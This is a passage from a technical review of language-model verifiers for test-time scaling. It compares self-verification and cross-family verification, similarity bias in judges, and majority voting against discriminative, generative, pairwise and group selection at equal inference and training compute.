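Because weak generators make more obvious errors, a good verifier can bring their accuracy closer to that of strong ones. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was 2.5 points, a reduction of 75.7%. This was a favorable case, since verification usually closed 30–50% of the gap over whole subject areas.

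Part of the narrowing would happen even if the verifier caught both generators' errors equally well. Suppose it accepts correct answers four times as often as incorrect ones. Filtering then raises a generator with 70% accuracy to 90% and one with 80% to 94%, which cuts the gap from 10 points to 4. The same verifier widens the gap at low accuracy, raising generators at 10% and 20% to 31% and 50%. Consistent with this, the largest Gemma model kept a clear lead on hard problems after verification.

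### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, science questions, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. Sixteen were base models, which are trained only to continue text. The other 21 were also post-trained to follow instructions or to reason before answering.

Their main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's own accuracy:

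gain = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

With p = 0.3, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the gain is 33 points, which is the improvement on a single problem from rejection sampling with unlimited attempts. Verifier accuracy can be misleading. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

Lu and colleagues tested the measure by resampling with all 144 generator-verifier pairings of 12 models. The generator tried up to nine times and kept its last answer if the verifier accepted none. As predicted, the measured improvements were smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when the verifier came from a different family. The measurements were noisy where the predicted gains were small.

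Verifier gain can still overstate the benefit because it pools the accepted answers from all problems. Suppose a generator always solves half of a benchmark and never solves the other half, and on every problem the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers (t = 0.8) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). Then 80% of accepted answers are correct and the generator's accuracy is 50%, so the verifier gain is 30 points. But resampling until the verifier accepts an answer leaves accuracy at 50%, because the generator's answers to any given problem are either all right or all wrong. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by calculating the share of accepted answers that are correct for each problem before averaging.

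### Verification within and across families

In the survey by Lu and colleagues, larger verifiers were more accurate overall and rejected fewer correct answers, but they did not reliably accept fewer wrong ones. Among post-trained models, better problem solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept those from other families.

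Verifier gain was smallest for self-verification, somewhat larger when the verifier and solver were different models from the same family, and largest when they came from different families. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, self-verification produced almost no gain. Post-training raised the problem-solving accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average and made them better at verifying other families' answers, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

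Lu and colleagues suggest that verifiers favor solutions that resemble their own. They turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings of different models' solutions to the same problems. The more similar the verifier's solutions were to the generator's, the more of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across model families, greater similarity also went with lower verifier gain.

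However, this comparison does not hold the generator's strength constant. When a strong verifier judges its own work, the generator is also strong, so its errors are fewer and harder to catch. When the same verifier judges other families' solutions, its average gain includes results from much weaker generators. Some of the advantage of verification across families would therefore appear even if verifiers had no preference for familiar reasoning.

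A similar contrast exists within a single model family. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested base models as verifiers of their own and each other's solutions. It defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the solutions that remain after filtering minus the generator's original accuracy. This gap is calculated problem by problem, unlike verifier gain. The table gives the gap in percentage points for Qwen2 models on GSM8K, with verifiers that explained their reasoning and scored each solution from 1 to 10.

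| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

As a verifier, the 72B model improved results by 2.3 points on its own solutions and by an average of 14.0 points on those of the three smaller models. All four models belong to the same family, so differences between model families cannot explain the gap. The smallest verifier made the two largest generators' results worse.

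### Self-verification and pretraining compute

Song and colleagues found that gains from self-verification grow with pretraining compute, the computation used in a model's initial training. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that strong models gain almost nothing from self-verification.

The growth appears in the relative gap, which is the gap on each problem divided by the room for improvement on that problem. Going from 50% to 55% correct is a relative gap of 10%, and going from 90% to 92% is one of 20%. With some ways of prompting the verifier, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, but the gap in percentage points did not. The preprint, *Mind the Gap* (2024), lists results for Qwen1.5 models that scored their own GSM8K solutions. The last column is a rough approximation of the relative gap, calculated as the overall gain divided by the share of wrong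 solutions.

| Model size | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gain (points) | Gain relative to wrong solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.5 | 10 |

From 4B to 72B, the gain in points barely changes, while the relative gain more than doubles because fewer wrong solutions remain. The conflict with Lu and colleagues therefore depends partly on whether gains are measured in points or in relative terms. The verification method also matters. When Song and colleagues filtered by the probability that a model assigned to the word "Correct", without any written reasoning, the 14B model's accuracy fell.

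Another difference is that Song and colleagues tested only base models, whereas the near-zero gains in the later survey came from models trained to reason. Lu and colleagues propose that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check adds little. They found phrases such as "let me verify" and "wait" in 73–96% of solutions from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families but only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The older families also gained more from self-verification, which fits both this explanation and the earlier findings.

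The evidence is only a correlation, and a model can write "wait" without catching an error. Lu and colleagues also suggest that post-training makes a model's samples more alike, so that fewer problems have both right and wrong answers to choose between. A direct test would be to suppress the checks in one reasoning model and measure whether self-verification then helps more.

### Different models and stronger models

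Lu and colleagues recommend choosing a verifier that "thinks differently" from the generator, but a different verifier is often also a stronger one. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkers given the same candidates and prompt. Small open models answered each problem four times, and a checker could overturn the majority vote when the answers disagreed. A stronger, separate model improved on majority voting by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. When the small models checked their own answers, accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. These results show the risk of self-checking, but they do not separate the benefit of a different model from that of a stronger one.

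Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, had seven samples from one model vote on each hard MATH-500 problem, then replaced one of the seven votes with a vote from another model. With GPT-4o mini as the generator and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the verifier, accuracy rose by 24.2 points on problems decided by a single vote. With the roles reversed, it fell by 11.2 points. The two models differed equally from each other in both experiments, so difference alone does not make a verifier useful. Shu counted each vote as right or wrong, which requires reference answers. Under ordinary voting on final answers, the benefit of the strong verifier remained, but the loss from the weak one shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

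Shu's results also suggest why another opinion from the same model adds little. Individual GPT-4o mini votes were right 65% of the time overall but only 44% on the closely contested problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right about 86% of the time in both cases.

Other studies do find an effect of similarity after accounting for strength. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis adjusted for some verifiers being more lenient and some generators' errors being more convincing.

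Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of ten-choice questions right. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 9, or 64%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.44. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

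Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Larger judges seem less affected. The partial correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60–0.65 for judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 0.35–0.45 for those with 70 billion or more. A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one, so the higher marks need not come from recognizing a familiar style.

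Models from different families can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. Before pairing two models, a developer can compare their errors on a sample of labelled problems.

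### Tasks that are easier to verify

In the survey by Lu and colleagues, verification helped more on mathematics and logic tasks, such as GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and the logic puzzle 3SAT, than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes far less work than filling one in, but checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as recalling it. Gains were also smaller for matrix multiplication, because checking a product means repeating much of the calculation.

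Base models showed a similar divide. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Qwen2 models of every size gained less than one point by checking their own answers. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72B model improved from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B models gained nothing. Small verifiers can therefore struggle even with tasks that are easy to verify in principle. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks.

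### Confounded comparisons and prompted verifiers

Surveys cannot isolate the effect of verifier size, because models that differ in size usually also differ in training data, training method and release date. Qwen3-32B solved more of the hard mathematics problems than Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice its size. A trend line through such models describes the models available at the time, and newer small models can quickly make it obsolete. Comparisons within one family, like the one in the Qwen2 table above, remove some of these differences but include only a few models.

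Families can also overlap. Lu and colleagues count the DeepSeek-R1 models as a separate family, but the versions they tested are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Some of the survey's cross-family pairs therefore share much of their initial training.

Limits on output length can affect some models more than others. Song and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per output, too few for a long check. Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192 and discarded outputs without a final answer in the required format. If a reasoning model runs out of tokens mainly on hard problems, discarding those outputs leaves an easier set of problems.

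A prompted model's rank may also change once a developer trains it as a verifier. A survey of untrained models would not have shown how much Khalifa and colleagues' 1.5B model improved after a little training.

Even changing the prompt can alter the ranking. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A strict step-by-step prompt made models reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models' averages.

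Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that suited small models. One prompt had the verifier repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. This helped with a common failure in which the verifier silently filled a gap in the argument and accepted the proof. A combination of eight prompts, with 12 calls per proof, raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three test sets, above both frontier models.

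## Comparisons at equal inference cost

Verifiers that reason at length or check each candidate many times often select better, but a system could use that computation to generate more candidates instead. Most of the experiments described so far gave every selector the same N candidates and did not count the computation used for verification. A compute-matched comparison gives each method the same total computation, including verification.

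### Counting operations

A language model with P parameters uses about 2P floating-point operations (FLOPs) for each token it reads or writes, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so P counts only those.

Suppose a 7B generator writes solutions of 2,000 tokens.

| Task | Tokens | Operations | Cost relative to one solution |
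|---|---|---|---|
| 7B generator writes a solution | 2,000 written | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 1.5B discriminative verifier scores it | 2,000 read | 6 × 10¹² | 0.21 |
| 7B generative verifier checks it once | 2,000 read, 1,500 written | 4.9 × 10¹³ | 1.75 |

A single written check takes more compute than generating another solution. A compute budget of 1.12 × 10¹⁵ operations covers 40 solutions and a majority vote, 32 solutions with a discriminative score each, or 14 solutions with one written check each. With four checks per solution, it covers only five. Caching raises this to eight, because the verifier reads each solution once and reuses the stored results for all four checks.

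Studies differ in whether they count the tokens a model reads, which can greatly change what counts as an equal budget. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites a solution as small steps, has language models judge each step, and gives no answer if they object. The system wrote about 45,000 tokens and read about 72,000 per problem. The solver wrote 5,300 tokens and read 800 per attempt, so the same budget allows eight attempts if only written tokens count and 19 if all tokens count.

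Gupta and colleagues compared the step checker with voting over eight attempts, which gave an answer only when enough attempts agreed. On 100 GPQA science questions, both methods answered 35% of the time. The step checker's answers were right 87.6% of the time and voting's 82.9%, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −8.2 to 18.5 percentage points, so neither was clearly better.

### What the count leaves out

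Two methods with the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time. A model processes input tokens in parallel but generates output tokens one at a time, and the processor must load the model's weights from memory for each new token. Memory bandwidth therefore often limits generation speed more than arithmetic speed does. Batching, which means processing several texts together, lets them share each load of the weights.

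*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured generation and scoring times on one H100 GPU, with a 32B generator and problems from the 2025 AIME. One solution took 273 seconds and four took 288, so the extra three added only 15 seconds. At larger numbers the GPU was busy, and 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds. Scoring those 32 with a 1.5B discriminative verifier took 1.7 seconds, or 0.1% of the generation time, although the verifier used 2% as many operations as the generator.

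The 2P rule also leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the part of a model that relates each token to all earlier ones. This compute grows with the square of the text's length, so it matters most for long solutions. The order of work also matters, because extra solutions can be generated in parallel with the first ones, while a verifier usually has to wait for finished solutions.

### Majority voting against written checks

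Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with generative verification at equal compute. The same model wrote the solutions and checked them, and the system returned the solution with the highest average score. They measured cost as

C = S(1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. The formula counts only written tokens. This understates the cost of a single check but matters little with many checks per solution and caching. Singhi and colleagues also set λ from the maximum lengths they allowed, not from the lengths the models actually wrote.

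With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, a fine-tuned verifier that wrote 32 checks per solution matched the accuracy of majority voting while using a quarter as many solutions. If each check takes twice the compute of a solution (λ = 2), a solution and its 32 checks take 65 times the compute of the solution alone, so with a quarter as many solutions the verifier still uses about 16 times as much compute as majority voting. When Singhi and colleagues plotted accuracy against total compute, the verifier needed 8 times the compute of majority voting to match it.

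The table gives their results for several models. Each multiple compares the verifier's compute with that of majority voting.

| Model | Problems | Compute to match voting | Largest reported gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16× | accuracy almost doubles | 256× |
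| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The lines cross because majority voting stops improving at around 128 solutions for the 8B model on MATH. Once there are enough samples to identify the generator's most common answer, adding more doesn't change the result. A verifier can still pick a less common answer, which explains why it helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, it raised accuracy by up to 30% relative to voting.

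The smaller gains are uncertain because the tests used only 128 MATH problems, 64 GPQA questions and 30 problems from each AIME. A gain of 1.7% on MATH is about two problems.

Two features of the design probably made verification appear to need more compute than necessary. The system did not combine the verifier's scores with voting, so it ignored how many solutions reached the same answer. Each model also verified its own solutions, the setting in which Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains from verification.

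Better checks also reduce the compute a verifier needs. After fine-tuning on checks written by GPT-4o, the 8B model matched the accuracy of its prompted version with up to 16 times less compute. The crossing points in the table therefore apply to particular verifiers from early 2025, and better verifiers should overtake voting at smaller budgets.

### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

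Above the crossing point, a system has to divide its budget, C, between solutions and checks. Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws to the best division at each budget. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. The table shows what a tenfold increase in budget implies for the three models they tested.

| Model | Exponent for solutions | Exponent for checks | Solutions multiply by | Checks per solution multiply by |
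|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 4.9 | 2.7 |

In all three cases the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. A likely reason is that repeated checks by one model correct only its random mistakes, while a new solution may contain a correct answer that none of the others reached.

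The exponents do not work well as a universal rule. Iyengar adapted them to other allocation problems and compared them with a planner that measures the generators and verifiers on a small pilot sample, then divides the budget using the success formula for imperfect verifiers. On unseen tasks, the planner came within 0.8 points of the best division chosen in hindsight, while every fixed rule, including the one adapted from Singhi and colleagues, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

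### Cheap scores combined with votes

A discriminative verifier leaves most of the budget for solutions, but its scores are less reliable. Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5B verifier on competition mathematics and combined its scores with majority voting in two ways: score-weighted voting and pessimistic verification. Pessimistic verification applies Shi and Jin's formula, with its penalty for answers that have little support, to one score per candidate:

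average score − α ln N / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of candidates with that answer. With α = 0 only the average score counts, and with a very large α the method becomes majority voting.

In the pencil problem, with eight candidates and α = 0.5, the correct answer, 23, appears in two candidates with an average score of 0.775, so it gets 0.775 − 0.347 = 0.43. The wrong answer 16 appears in one candidate with a score of 0.91, so it gets 0.91 − 0.52 = 0.39. The most common answer, 46, gets 0.10, so 23 wins. With α = 0.1, 16 would win by 0.81 to 0.71. Shi and Jin used 0.1 for their strong verifier, while Montgomery and colleagues found that about 0.5 worked best for their weaker one.

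The table shows accuracy in percent with 32 candidates from a 32B generator. LiveBench Math is another set of mathematics problems.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

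The verifier alone did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics tests. Both combinations beat voting on all four tests, using 2% more computation. The AIME gains are less than one problem out of 30, and the paper's narrow error margins reflect only the random choice of candidates, not the choice of problems. The consistent gains across four benchmarks are better evidence than the gain on any one of them.

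Montgomery and colleagues used Heimdall, the 32B generative verifier trained by Shi and Jin, for the comparison with written checks. They also combined its verdicts with votes. Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. Checking each one once with Heimdall took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶, about 76 times as many as scoring them with the 1.5B verifier.

The generative method did best with two written checks per solution, but combining discriminative scores with votes still did better at budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The lead was 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations and 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. A budget of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations allows about 34 solutions with discriminative scores, or about eight with two written checks each. Above that budget, extra solutions added little, and the generative method's better verdicts put it ahead.

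The discriminative method's 15.3-point lead on AIME 2025, which the paper's abstract emphasizes, was measured at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. According to the paper's timings, the generative method can write and check only one solution in that time, so it has nothing to choose from, while the discriminative method can choose among 16. The lead shrinks to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, when the generative method can check four solutions.

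The two verifiers also differ in size by a factor of about 20. The experiment shows that a small discriminative verifier gives better results than a large generative one for the same compute at ordinary budgets, but it doesn't show how a 1.5B generative verifier would perform.

### When a discriminative verifier is expensive

A discriminative verifier adds little compute only if it is small compared with the generator. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired a 1.5B generator with a 7B process reward model, so scoring a solution took almost five times as much compute as generating it. The table gives operations per MATH problem and accuracy in percent.

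| Method | Solutions | Operations (trillions) | MATH | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 5 | 9.1 | 75.2 | 53.0 |
| Majority voting | 25 | 44.6 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| Weighted voting | 5 | 52.0 | 78.0 | 54.5 |
| Weighted voting | 25 | 253.1 | 80.5 | 59.4 |

Weighted voting scores higher on average than plain voting when both use the same number of solutions. When compute is roughly equal, plain voting over 25 solutions beats weighted voting over five on average, even though weighted voting uses slightly more. Weighted voting still wins on MATH, whose training problems supplied the verifier's training data. Plain voting is level or ahead on the other four benchmarks, which cover olympiad mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles. Whether a verifier's score is worth the compute of several extra votes therefore depends on how well the verifier performs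 in that subject.

Combining scores with votes can also reduce accuracy. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, weighted voting lowered the accuracy of a 7B process reward model on all five mathematics benchmarks. The generator was a weak 1.5B model, and majority voting was the least accurate selector on every benchmark. In the experiment by Montgomery and colleagues, votes were usually a stronger signal than scores. Adding votes to a verifier's scores seems to help when the votes are reliable and hurt when they mostly repeat the generator's mistakes.

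### Comparing two candidates at a time

Another weakness of scoring candidates separately is that the verifier may give many of them the same high score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a model gave 12 of its own 16 solutions 10 out of 10, and the system selected one that was too slow to pass the tests. When the model compared solutions in pairs, it favored a faster algorithm.

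Comparing every pair among 16 solutions takes 120 calls to the model, so V1 chooses its pairs in two stages. It first compares every solution a minimum number of times. Then it repeatedly pairs solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, because those comparisons are the most informative. In each comparison, the model rates both solutions from 1 to 10.

A solution's record is the share of comparisons it has won, weighted by the difference in ratings. If it wins one comparison 9 to 2 and loses another 6 to 7, its record is 7 / (7 + 1) = 0.875 rather than the unweighted 0.5. On 131 programming problems, choosing pairs this way gave 76.3% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for random pairs.

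With 16 solutions per problem, pairwise comparison raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B from 66.1% to 73.3% on one set of programming contests. In a software repair test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 issues. It resolved 26.3% of the issues with the first fix, 28.3% with the fix it rated highest when scoring each one separately, and 33.3% with the fix that won the pairwise comparisons.

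Singh and colleagues also compared the methods at equal numbers of model calls, counting both solutions and checks. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on programming problems using pairwise comparison and 33% using separate scores. Equal numbers of calls can still use different amounts of compute, because the model processes two solutions in each comparison. With the sizes in the worked example, a comparison takes 7.7 × 10¹³ operations, compared with 4.9 × 10¹³ for a separate check.

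The division of calls matters even more. A budget of 64 calls covers 32 solutions with one check each, or 16 solutions with 48 comparisons. In the worked example, the second option would use about 1.7 times as many operations. A 12-point lead may well remain after this correction, but the experiment does not show that it would. Some of the lead may also come from breaking ties, and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* found that finer scores can do this without comparisons.

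### Choosing from a whole group

A verifier can also read many candidates in one call and pick the best. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) gave a reasoning model summaries of up to 16 solutions per call. To choose among 64 solutions, the model picks a winner from each of four groups and then picks among the winners, which takes five calls in two rounds. A pairwise knockout takes 63 calls in six rounds. Both methods reached 72.1% accuracy on 256 competition problems with solutions from QwQ-32B.

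On the same candidates, majority voting reached 68.4% accuracy, separate written checks by QwQ-32B reached 69.1%, and weighted voting with a 72B discriminative reward model reached 66.8%. Repeating the group selection eight times and taking the most common choice raised its accuracy to 73.4%. Oracle accuracy was 85.2%.

Toshniwal and colleagues then asked whether the selection calls would be better used to generate more solutions. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of a majority vote over 2N solutions with that of generating N solutions and then making N selections.

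| Model | N | 2N solutions and a vote | N solutions and N selections | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 66.4 | 69.5 | +3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 8 | 66.8 | 69.5 | +2.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 68.0 | 71.9 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 82.8 | 82.4 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 84.4 | 85.9 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 84.4 | 87.1 | +2.7 |

This comparison also matches the number of calls, not operations, and it leaves out the compute for the summaries, which a separate 32B model wrote. But with QwQ-32B, group selection reached 71.9% accuracy from 16 solutions and 16 selections, while voting over 64 solutions reached only 68.4%. Group selection would therefore still be ahead at equal compute if each selection, including its share of the summaries, took as much compute as three solutions. The same argument holds for DeepSeek-R1, which reached 84.0% when voting over 64 solutions.

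These results seem to conflict with those of Singhi and colleagues, who found that QwQ-32B needed four times the compute of voting to match it. The difference is probably due to how compute grows with the number of checks. Checking each of N solutions separately V times takes NV calls. A group selection examines up to 16 solutions in one call, so 16 selections can examine each of 16 solutions 16 times using 16 long responses, whereas separate checking would need 256. The problems also differ, since Singhi and colleagues tested QwQ-32B only on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

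Group selection still takes time because it cannot begin until the solutions are finished. It also depends on a capable judge. With a 1.5B model as both generator and judge, GenSelect reached 35.6% on AIME problems with 16 candidates, while the multi-sequence verifier, which uses much less compute, reached 46.2%.

### A small verifier that reads all the candidates

The multi-sequence verifier is a discriminative verifier with a single transformer layer. It processes all N candidates together, using the hidden states that the generator computed while writing each final answer. For each answer, the layer learns how much weight to give information from that answer, from matching answers and from the whole set. The verifier also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer, so it can learn how much weight to give the votes instead of using a fixed formula.

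With 64 candidates from a 1.5B generator, a verifier that scores candidates together solved 58.7% of 134 problems from the AMC 12, a high-school math competition. The best verifier that scored candidates separately, a 7B process reward model, reached 55.2%. A version of the joint verifier that processed one candidate at a time did no better than a simple classifier, so the gain came from processing candidates together. The advantage became clear only at 16 candidates or more.

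Learning to use the votes also made the method less sensitive to errors in matching answers. With random decisions about whether two answers matched, its accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, while the accuracy of a single-candidate classifier with weighted voting fell from 32.1% to 24.6%.

The advantage remains when inference compute is counted, because the verifier adds almost nothing to the compute needed to generate the solutions. The verifier judged 16 finished candidates in 0.006 seconds, while GenSelect with the 1.5B model took about 130 seconds. Like HSRM, the verifier needs access to the generator's internals.

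A verifier that needs this little compute can also reduce the amount of generation. In a second version, it scores the intermediate answers of all the solutions as the generator writes them, and generation stops for all of them once one score passes a threshold. On MATH, this version reached the highest accuracy of the single-candidate verifiers with less than half as many generated tokens. The 7B model was too slow for this because it took 119 seconds to score the intermediate answers of 64 solutions, nearly as long as the 132 seconds the generator needed to write the reasoning.

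### More samples or better checking

Montgomery and colleagues argue that extra compute should usually go to generating more solutions, since no verifier can exceed oracle accuracy. But voting often fails to select a correct answer that the generator has already written. With 64 solutions from QwQ-32B, voting accuracy was 17 points below oracle accuracy, and doubling the number of solutions from 32 to 64 had raised voting accuracy by only 0.4 points.

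Which argument applies depends on the problem. If the correct answer is the most common one by only a small margin, a few more votes will usually identify it with less compute than written checks. If the generator makes one mistake more often than it gets the problem right, more votes make that mistake more likely to win, so a verifier is needed to select the correct answer. If correct solutions are very rare, the system first needs more samples, then a verifier with a very low false positive rate to find a correct one.

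Choosing among several answers adds little on easy problems. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B solved 99.3% of easy programming problems with one attempt. Pairwise comparison raised its accuracy by 15.4 percentage points on medium problems and by 23.7 points (from 40.2% to 63.9%) on hard ones.

For mathematics with a small compute budget, the evidence favors majority voting, plus scores from a small discriminative verifier if a test on similar problems shows that they help. Written checks of individual solutions become worthwhile once accuracy from voting has levelled off. Asking a strong reasoning model to select from a group of solutions can be worthwhile much earlier, from about eight solutions for DeepSeek-R1 and four for QwQ-32B. Voting cannot be used for proofs and most software patches, so the system needs some kind of verifier as soon as it has two samples to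 choose between.

A verifier can also check unfinished solutions. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) used filters to decide which intermediate steps a verifier should check. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 51.8%, while verifier calls per problem fell from 64 to 54. Fadeeva and colleagues used their 7B verifier, together with a second model that predicts whether a partial solution will succeed, to accept or reject steps as the generator wrote them. This method averaged 61.9% over the five benchmarks and used 265 trillion operations per MATH problem. When the verifier only weighted the votes of finished solutions, the average was 59.4%, with 253 trillion operations per MATH problem.

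## How to compare verifiers fairly across sizes and training budgets

A comparison at equal inference compute can still be unfair if one verifier has had more training than the other. Training is also harder to equalize than inference, because "the same training" can mean the same examples, updates, operations, money or labelling effort. Whether a larger verifier beats a smaller one can depend on which definition is used.

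### What equal training can mean

| What is equal | Question it answers | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Which size learns most from the labelled solutions a developer already has? | computation, roughly in proportion to size |
| Updates | Which size improves most over a fixed training schedule? | computation, and the number of tokens if some verifiers write longer checks |
| Operations | Which size makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation? | the amount of data |
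| Money | Which verifier should a developer with this budget train? | operations, because prices and hardware efficiency vary |
| Labelling effort | Which kind of label is worth collecting? | the number of labelled solutions, and computation |

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes about 6PD operations. For each token, processing takes 2P operations, as it does at inference, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly another 4P. With the same number of operations, a 1.5B verifier can train on about nine times as many tokens as a 14B one. In reinforcement learning, each token of a verifier's check takes another 2P operations because the verifier must generate it before training on it.

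Training both verifiers with the same number of operations favors the small one only if it has nine times as much useful data. If the labelled solutions run out, the small verifier has to repeat them, and Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes added little. Training both on the same number of examples avoids this problem but gives the larger model nine times the computation. An experimenter can make both comparisons by training each size for several durations and plotting accuracy against computation. With a constant learning rate, versions of the model saved during one long run can provide most of the points on that curve.

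In their *Aletheia* experiments, Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers of different sizes for the same number of updates and also reported costs in dollars. With the full training recipe, an update of the 14B verifier cost 4.7 times as much as an update of the 1.5B one, although the larger model has 9.3 times as many parameters. This gap may exist because the two models wrote verifications of different lengths, or because larger models can use a GPU more efficiently. Matching the models on dollars would therefore have given a different comparison from matching them on operations.

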